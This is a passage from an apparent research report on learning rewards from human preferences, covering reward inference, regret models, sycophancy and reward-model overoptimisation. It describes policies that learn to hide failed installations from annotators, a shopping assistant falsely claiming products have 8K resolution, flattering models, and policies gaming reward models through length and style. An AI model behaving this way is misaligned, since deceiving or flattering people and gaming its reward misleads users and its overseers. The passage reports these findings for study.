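Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can settle such questions. They start from the premise that a person's behaviour depends on both a reward function *R*, which describes what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

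The second premise is that many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, namely one that ignores the reward and always does what the person did. An annotator who always clicks on the shorter answer might fit any of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Advice that protects the reader | Stops reading early and takes the shorter answer if she has seen no difference |
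| Short answers | Always picks what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the shorter answer whatever she wants |
| Long answers | Always picks the opposite of what she wants |

Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the argument holds even when the observer knows what she would do in every situation. An assistant that picks one of these rewards and maximises it could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem which shows that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

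The third premise is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't pick out the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits contains a program for the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. Adding "and she wants nothing" to such a program takes only a few more symbols, so the bottom three descriptions in the table are all close to the shortest possible. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, which presumably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as a reasonable way to decide.

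The weakest step is the claim that the realistic pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. If the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to apply her real way of deciding to her real wants, the artificial pairs will be slightly longer than the true one. The same argument would seem to rule out using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, which few physicists would accept.

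Negating both parts of the true pair gives an alternative that is harder to dismiss. If a person has reward *R* and planner *p*, someone with reward −*R* who uses *p* to pursue the opposite of what she wants behaves identically. The second description is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for simpler descriptions barely favors the first, yet an assistant that adopted the wrong one would thwart the person instead of helping her.

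### Adding assumptions

People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* suggests what one of these assumptions might be. In its first sorting task, students saw 47 cards, each showing which bag of sweets someone had chosen, and ranked them by how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. The rankings from a model that inverted the Boltzmann formula differed from the students' mean ranking by an average of 2.3 positions per card, compared with 7.0 for a rule based only on how surprising each choice was. But the cards gave students no reason to think that the person choosing had been hurried or misinformed.

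One way around the problem is to assume that the person plans in a particular way, with particular biases. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be badly wrong too. An observer who thinks the late student overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again, which Shah and colleagues note nobody would want.

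The other approach is to learn how a person plans from tasks where her goal is already known, then use that to infer her goals elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how a demonstrator planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000.

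Planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5 per cent of the maximum on average. The same kind of network earned 79.7 per cent when trained to assume Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and 67.0 per cent when trained to assume perfect ones. A variant that was given none of the rewards, but started with the assumption that demonstrators plan well, earned about 86 per cent. Without that assumption it earned 2.6 per cent, which is broadly consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

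A network only approximates planning, however. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning calculation that assumes near-perfect demonstrators. The figures are percentages of the maximum reward:

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choices | Network that learned the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98.1 | 86.9 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 82.1 |
| Noisy | 8.7 | 91.4 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 8.7 | 79.2 |
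| Average of all twelve types | 71.9 | 89.5 |

Shah and his co-authors concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, even the overconfident one, because they still headed for the best square. The exact calculation failed on several of the noisy demonstrators. No human took part, so the results show only that the method can work when biases stay the same from task to task.

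Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. They report near-perfect results on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, and also tested the method on simulated robot tasks with deliberately poor demonstrations. With enough data, the network gives the best available estimate of the reward, even if nobody can describe the biases. If two goals lead to the same behaviour, that estimate is a compromise between them.

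The method requires the behaviour in training and in use to come from the same distribution. For example, a developer could give annotators pairs for which an expert has already established the better answer, and measure how often they miss a warning. That rate would help with new pairs only if annotators miss warnings equally often there, and the pairs that most need correcting are also hard for experts. Somebody must also supply the "known" rewards, so the labels contain the normative assumption.

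A developer can also combine several kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. Seeing how she plays when she already knows Bob's cards would help to tell them apart, as would knowing how she reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this kind of inference still relies on many assumptions about people.

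Errors can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her caution. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which one it is.

### Judging a result or judging a decision

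When annotators compare parts of a longer task, the developer has to decide what they are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people who compared two video clips preferred the one with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

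Knox and his co-authors propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip fell short of the best possible. If each action has a predictable result,

regret = *V*(start) − (partial return + *V*(end)),

where *V* is the total reward still obtainable from a position by acting as well as possible. The probability of preferring the first clip is σ(regret₂ − regret₁). Take a van that loses 1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the first clip.

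The difference also affects what a reward model could learn from unlimited data. If the reward for each step were +1 instead of −1, the van's best choice would be to drive forever. Comparisons based on regret could distinguish these two rewards, but comparisons based on partial return could not, because the change adds the same amount to both clips. An unknown constant in the reward does no harm when a model gives a single answer to a prompt, but it matters for an agent that decides when to stop.

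To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each volunteer then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, the experimenters had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better and led to better driving. The experimenters had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than moving at random.

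Unlike annotators of text, the volunteers knew exactly what everything was worth. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, and Knox and his co-authors deliberately made this difficult in the game. Their results show that people consider where the van is at the end of a clip, but not that they calculate regret accurately.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers assume people judge behavior by partial return (the sum of its rewards), but people actually judge by regret (how far it falls short of optimal). The number fitted to each action is then the action's value minus that of the best available action, so it is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest. An agent that maximizes the sum of these numbers should still behave well, since only the best actions avoid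 a loss. But if fitting errors push some of these numbers slightly above zero, the agent may be able to earn reward by repeating those actions and never finishing the task.

### What annotators cannot see

An annotator who judges an agent often sees a report or a log instead of everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when she fills the gaps with her own beliefs.

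Suppose an assistant installs a program for a user. A working installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. A long log subtracts 1 because it wastes the user's time. The annotator sees only the screen. If it shows nothing, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the installation worked.

| What the assistant did | What the annotator sees | Her estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
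| Succeeded without comment | Nothing | 6 | 10 |
| Succeeded and printed a long log | Proof of success | 9 | 9 |
| Failed and showed the error | An error | 0 | 0 |
| Failed and suppressed the error | Nothing | 6 | 0 |

A policy trained on the annotator's estimates learns to suppress errors when it fails. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because it makes the annotator overestimate the result. The policy also learns to print the long log when it succeeds, which impresses the annotator but takes up the user's time. They call this overjustification. They prove that if training on such judgements produces a worse policy than training on the true values, that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the best policy.

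The annotator's estimates are sensible given what she can see, at least until the assistant starts to hide its failures and a blank screen becomes a bad sign. If the developer knows what she saw and believed, he can sometimes work out the true values. In other cases, different rewards would lead to the same judgements, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Showing the annotator the exit code, which records whether the installation worked, would remove the problem in this example.

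### Judging before the consequences

Often the missing facts are about the future. An annotator who rates shopping advice has to predict whether the buyer will be happy, and the advice itself influences her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings reward an assistant for raising expectations. They propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome first, so that evaluators can judge with hindsight and rely less on prediction.

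In the main experiment, an assistant advised a customer who was choosing among three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked what he needed. If he bought a suitable product, his score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price he paid. For example, he would score 0.8 for paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400.

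A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both the customer and the evaluator, while smaller Llama models played the assistant. The larger model compared their conversations, and the smaller models then trained on 10,000 of its comparisons. When the evaluator judged straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the customer's actual score fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant said that two of the three had it when none did. When the evaluator saw what the customer had bought and how it had turned out before judging, satisfaction and the actual score both rose, and the assistant said that no television met the requirement.

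A simulated outcome can help even if it is inaccurate. A false claim about a television makes a customer more optimistic, but the simulator can generate the outcome without using the claim. The assistant then gains nothing by exaggerating.

Language models supplied the training judgements, but Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, who did better and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on hindsight. Shopping is relatively easy to simulate, because a developer can check a table of features to see whether a television has 8K resolution. A developer simulating what happens to the man with the sore back would need to know how often a few days of ibuprofen damage the kidneys of someone taking the same tablets as him. If the simulator leaves out a harm, evaluators with hindsight will miss it too.

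### Differences that are hard to notice

Sometimes all the facts are on the screen but the annotator doesn't take them in. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from an economic theory in which people pay attention only as far as it seems worth the effort. In this report's notation, his model is

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = σ(*d* + ηΔ),

where Δ is the gap in value that the annotator would see after careful thought. The sharpness η now depends on the pair, and is low when the difference is hard to spot. The default *d* covers whatever sways her regardless of the merits, such as the order of the answers or their format.

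If *d* is zero, people prefer the better answer 55 per cent of the time both when Δ = 0.2 and η = 1 and when Δ = 4 and η = 0.05. The answers in the first pair are almost equally good, while in the second pair one is much better but few people notice why. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same small gap in reward. Xing considers the second kind of pair more dangerous because it includes answers that are fluent but subtly misleading.

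Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking, as uneven noise did for the long and short answers about ibuprofen in the last section. Xing constructs a similar case in which the majority is right about every pair but the second-best item gets the highest fitted score.

Adding annotators is an inefficient way to make up for inattention. The number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows in proportion to 1/(η²Δ²). If η falls from 1 to 0.1, the developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and if η is zero, no number is enough. It would often be cheaper to highlight the passages where two answers disagree than to collect more comparisons.

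Xing looked for signs of limited attention in two sets of data. Votes from Chatbot Arena contained more circular preferences than chance would produce, so no single score per model could reproduce them. Attention that varies between pairs would have this effect, but so would disagreement among voters, and it isn't possible to tell from the votes which was responsible. In the second dataset, people compared things by eye. How sharply they distinguished the options varied sixfold, and they tended to choose whichever option they had looked at more. Their response times also gave information about the size of the gap between the options, which a single choice does not. Developers could record response times for text, although a slow answer might only mean that the text was long.

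### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken belief or praising weak work. Each of the problems above can encourage sycophancy. An annotator may choose an answer that agrees with a false belief because she doesn't know the belief is false, doesn't foresee where it will lead, or finds agreement easier to accept than an answer she has to check.

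*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's comparison data. The study used a language model to label features of the responses, such as whether they were truthful or well written, and then tested which features predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors that annotators would prefer a response, though they were also more likely to prefer truthful ones.

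They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a plain truthful one 95 per cent of the time. Truthful answers that also explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human judges also chose some of the sycophantic answers, more often when the misconception was hard to detect.

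The problem persisted in later models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which had weakened the main reward signal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In its experiments, sycophantic advice about a quarrel made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. Participants still rated this advice as better and were more willing to use the model again.

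Asking users instead of contractors therefore doesn't solve the problem, since users also enjoy flattery. Changing when people judge may help. Liang and colleagues tested their shopping assistants, without further training, on benchmarks that cover sycophancy, false statements and privacy. The assistants trained on immediate judgements did worse than the original model, and those trained on judgements made with hindsight did better than both. Learning to be honest about televisions seems to have carried over to other subjects, at least in these small models.

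### A mistake or a taste

The hurried annotators chose the short answer about ibuprofen 62 per cent of the time. If the developer highlights the warning and asks them again, and the share falls to 20 per cent, he might reasonably conclude that most of the original votes for the short answer were mistakes and that the remaining 20 per cent reflect what people want.

Xing would not necessarily accept those remaining votes either. He treats a steady liking for concise answers as a default, separate from the value a person would see on reflection. Such a liking is hard to detect because it fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, as a bonus added to the score of every short answer. But brevity can be part of what makes an answer useful. Someone with a sore back who is reading on a phone may have good reasons to want two sentences, and may give up on a longer answer before reaching the warning.

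The developer could go further and show the annotators a simulated patient whose kidneys fail. More of them would probably switch to the long answer. Some would be correcting an underestimate of the risk, while others might be overreacting to a vivid story about a rare event. Asking them which judgement was rational may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

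The same annotators thus choose differently when they skim, when they see the highlighted warning and when they see the patient. Developers who train on any one of these sets of choices make a normative assumption about which judgement counts, and they may make it without noticing when they design the screen that shows the two answers.

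## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

A reward model can predict comparisons well and still be a bad target for training. Developers usually test it on pairs of ordinary responses, but optimisation searches for the responses with the highest scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and a harder search turns up more of the overestimated ones. This happens even if annotators never make the mistakes described in the previous section.

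### Picking the top score

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to the question about ibuprofen, each with a true value of 1. The reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 16 such errors averages 0.88, so the top score averages 1.88, even though the answer the user gets is still worth 1. With 1,000 such answers, the top score averages 2.62.

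If the answers also differ in quality, the one with the top score will usually be better than average, but by less than its score suggests. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the score advantage that reflects real quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half the advantage is real. Such errors waste some of the effort spent on optimisation, but they don't make the answers worse, because average quality still rises with the score.

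Answers get worse if the largest errors are on unusual responses, which appear in few comparisons. Suppose 99 responses in 100 are of a familiar kind. Their quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other one in 100 repeats its advice for several pages. Such a response is worth −2, but the annotators saw hardly any, and the model gives it a score of 5. This model ranks 98 per cent of random pairs correctly. In best-of-*n* sampling, a program generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, with these results:

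| Responses generated, *n* | Average score of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 3.60 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 4.83 | −1.63 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while the true value peaks and then falls sharply. At least one repetitive response appears in 15 per cent of batches of 16 responses and in 92 per cent of batches of 256.

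Not every error in a reward model does harm when the reward is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overestimates every response by the same amount, which changes no ranking. Errors do harm when they favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the decline directly would require fresh human judgements at every stage of optimisation, which would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's reward model, with six billion parameters, in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking whichever response this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised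 a policy against one of these proxies and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

Both scores rose at first, but the gold score then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. This happened with both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning by PPO. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve as a function of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy.

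For best-of-*n* sampling, *d* depends only on *n*. Let *u* be the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Keeping the best of *n* multiplies that response's probability by *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses kept. Log *u* averages −1/*n* over those responses, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

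The fitted gold scores, measured from the base policy's average, are

best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

Here *a* reflects the early gains and *b* reflects the strength of the later decline, and both differ between methods. The curves peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-*n* and *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, the policy loses its entire gain at four times the peak's divergence with best-of-*n* and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning.

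Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-*n* curve using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small *d*, because its slope grows without limit as *d* approaches zero. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the base policy than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise.

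Larger proxies had smaller values of *b*, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The design can't detect failures that come from errors in the human labels. If InstructGPT's annotators missed warnings in the third paragraph, the gold model learned to miss them too, and a policy could drop such warnings without lowering its gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and its labels, and that the labels also differ from what people want.

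### Later measurements

Overoptimisation also happens when there is no separate reward model, because the policy still learns an implicit reward from the same limited pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) judged policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

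Rewards based on written criteria can show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores of a policy trained on medical questions rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

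But gold reward does not always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, yet gold reward levelled off and stayed level. The study used two gold models from different families to define quality and a judge from another family to check it, so the result is less likely to reflect one gold model's quirks.

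Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the gain, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In their theory, the true values of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and provides no information about any others, so a policy can at best find the highest of about 2*M* draws. That limits its average gain to roughly *s*√(2 log 2*M*). A limit of *K* on the divergence separately restricts the gain to *s*√(2*K*). The smaller limit applies, so a developer should let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*.

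They tested the first limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they chose the *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. As *M* rose from 600 to 300,000, the gain at the peak was very close to linear in √(log *M*), with or without added noise that changed a third of the labels. Over this range √(log *M*) grows by only 40 per cent, so extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns.

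This evidence does not firmly establish the formula. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log *M* fitted almost as well as √(log *M*), which had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may therefore come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons. The theory also assumes that judging one response reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas developers rely on reward models to generalise. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

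Another open question is whether larger policies exploit a reward model sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the evidence that policy size matters little comes from only two sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. They trained a gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to identify the preferred story in each pair. The judge agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. It then labelled data to train smaller judges, which supplied the preferences for DPO on new stories that the policy generated throughout training. Some judges named the better story immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

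With a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy reached its best gold rating at about step 130 and the next largest at about step 320. The two smallest were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. Larger policies may therefore begin to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence. Both studies found that a large reward model helps. In Raychev's, among judges that answered without reasoning first, one with 14 billion parameters trained a four-billion-parameter policy better than any smaller judge did.

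### Length, tone and other shortcuts

A policy often exploits a feature that correlated with quality in the comparisons. Suppose the annotated answers run from 50 to 300 words, and longer ones usually win because they contain more useful facts. A network that adds 0.4 to the score for every 100 words will predict most of these choices correctly. The loss depends only on how well the scores predict which answer won, so training pushes the network towards this shortcut even though the annotators were looking for facts. Length adds at most 1.2 to the score of an annotated answer, but a policy that writes 2,000 words gets a bonus of 8, even if the extra words add no facts.

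Gao and colleagues separate two faults that this example combines. Length may improve answers up to a point that the comparisons never reached, so that the reward model extrapolates too far. Or length may never improve answers itself and only correlate with information, in which case the correlation fails as soon as the policy adds words without adding information. In other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, they saw optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the base policy, relied more on length.

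Style can also converge. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect that stories for other prompts begin the same way.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured how much a few simple features help to predict human choices. They trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. All scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then added four features of each response: its length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity and how closely its meaning matched the prompt's. The best score rose to 0.84. No feature had much effect by itself, so removing one shortcut may not remove the effect it has in combination with others.

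Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, devised a way to find out which features a particular reward model has absorbed. They compared two versions of a small open-source reward model, one trained with the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs and one without. GPT-4 marked each response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the data should teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted the equation

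score = constant for the pair + Σ (imprint of feature × 1 if the response has it, 0 if not).

The imprint estimates how much a feature adds to the score when the other 18 stay the same. For harmlessness, it was −0.85 in the version without the HH-RLHF pairs and 2.09 in the version with them. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training with these pairs moved the scores towards the intended values, but eloquence still added to the score. The imprints are correlations, however, so a quality that GPT-4 was not asked to mark could account for some of them.

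The reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26 per cent of pairs, even though it had trained on those pairs. Revel and her colleagues sorted the pairs by what had happened to them:

| Before training on the pairs | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
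| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

On the pairs the reward model kept getting wrong, GPT-4 usually disagreed with the human too. Some of these pairs were probably labelled carelessly, and it is better if a reward model doesn't reproduce those labels. But two language models can also share a bias, and the table is consistent with either explanation. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the reward model disagree with the human choices more often, which careless labels do not explain.

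### Why accuracy on comparisons is not enough

Reward models are usually tested by the percentage of held-out comparisons they get right. One weakness of this test is that the policy writes different responses from those in the test, and its responses keep changing during training. Another, identified in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

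Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable if it scores above the policy's current average and less probable if it scores below, with larger changes for scores further from the average. If all the responses the policy is likely to write score almost the same, training barely changes the policy, even if the scores rank them perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by their variance over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long.

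To test this, they used one reward model as the ground truth and trained others on its labels, with varying shares of the training pairs written by the policy itself. They also made a flattened copy of the ground truth, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing the variances:

| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Variance |
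|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Flattened ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A benchmark made of other models' responses would rank the third reward model above the first, although the first is more accurate on what the policy writes. The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

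After one pass, the correlation between variance and the true improvement was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's responses it was −0.28, but this is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because the set included one whose variance Razin and colleagues had deliberately reduced. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, 0.94.

They also tested four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, with several policies. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking can identify the best one for every policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but much of that increase was not matched by true improvement. In best-of-*n* sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the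 best choice.

Accuracy can also mislead a developer who is deciding when to stop training a reward model. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The policy trained with a version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of test pairs wrote stories that the gold judge rated higher than those from a policy trained with a later version, which agreed on 82.3 per cent.

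### Remedies

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it limits how far the policy moves whether or not the move is good. In the example with the repetitive answers, a policy that wrote nothing else would have a divergence of only log 100, or 4.6. The formula for the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × score) and rescales, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 increases the repetitive answers' share of the probability from 10 to 48 per cent and lowers the average true value from 0.26 to −0.43. Both averages are well below the 1.21 that best-of-16 sampling achieved, because the formula depends on the size of the mistaken score as well as its rank.

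Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths with one judge, and the weakest, a fiftieth of the strongest, gave the highest gold rating. They don't know whether an even weaker penalty would have done better, or whether the order would have changed in a longer run.

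An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models whose scores are combined. If four models make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores halves the typical error, and the top score among 16 equally good answers is then too high by 0.44 instead of 0.88. A more cautious developer can also lower the combined score when the models disagree, which they tend to do where training data are scarce. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends such estimates of uncertainty as a practical approach. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same shortcuts, and if all four overrate long answers, their scores will agree despite the error. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier studies that ensembles make rewards more robust but do not remove every weakness that a policy can exploit.

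Training can also make the reward model less confident. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) add a penalty for departing from the assumption that both responses are equally likely to be preferred. This stops the predicted probability for a training pair from approaching 100 per cent, which they present as a guarantee against over-optimisation. The guarantee covers only the training pairs, so an unfamiliar response could still receive a high score.

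A developer can measure length and subtract a penalty for each word, but this does not always prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction of this kind changed how much the win rate improved at a given divergence, but over-optimisation still occurred and may have become worse. One possible reason is that a policy that can no longer increase its reward through length learns to exploit other shortcuts more.

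Collecting new comparisons addresses the shortage of data more directly. Annotators judge what the policy now writes, including any strange answers it has learned to favour, and the developer retrains the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that early responses include few good ones, so a reward model trained only on them is least reliable when it gives high scores. It also notes that repeated labelling is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If the policy covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by *bd* log *k*. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The survey *Reward Hacking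 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

When a policy writes new responses, its judge needs to be retrained on new judgements of them. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the policies wrote new stories throughout, but the judges had learned only from stories by people and were never retrained. Both kinds of judge got worse after their policies had peaked.

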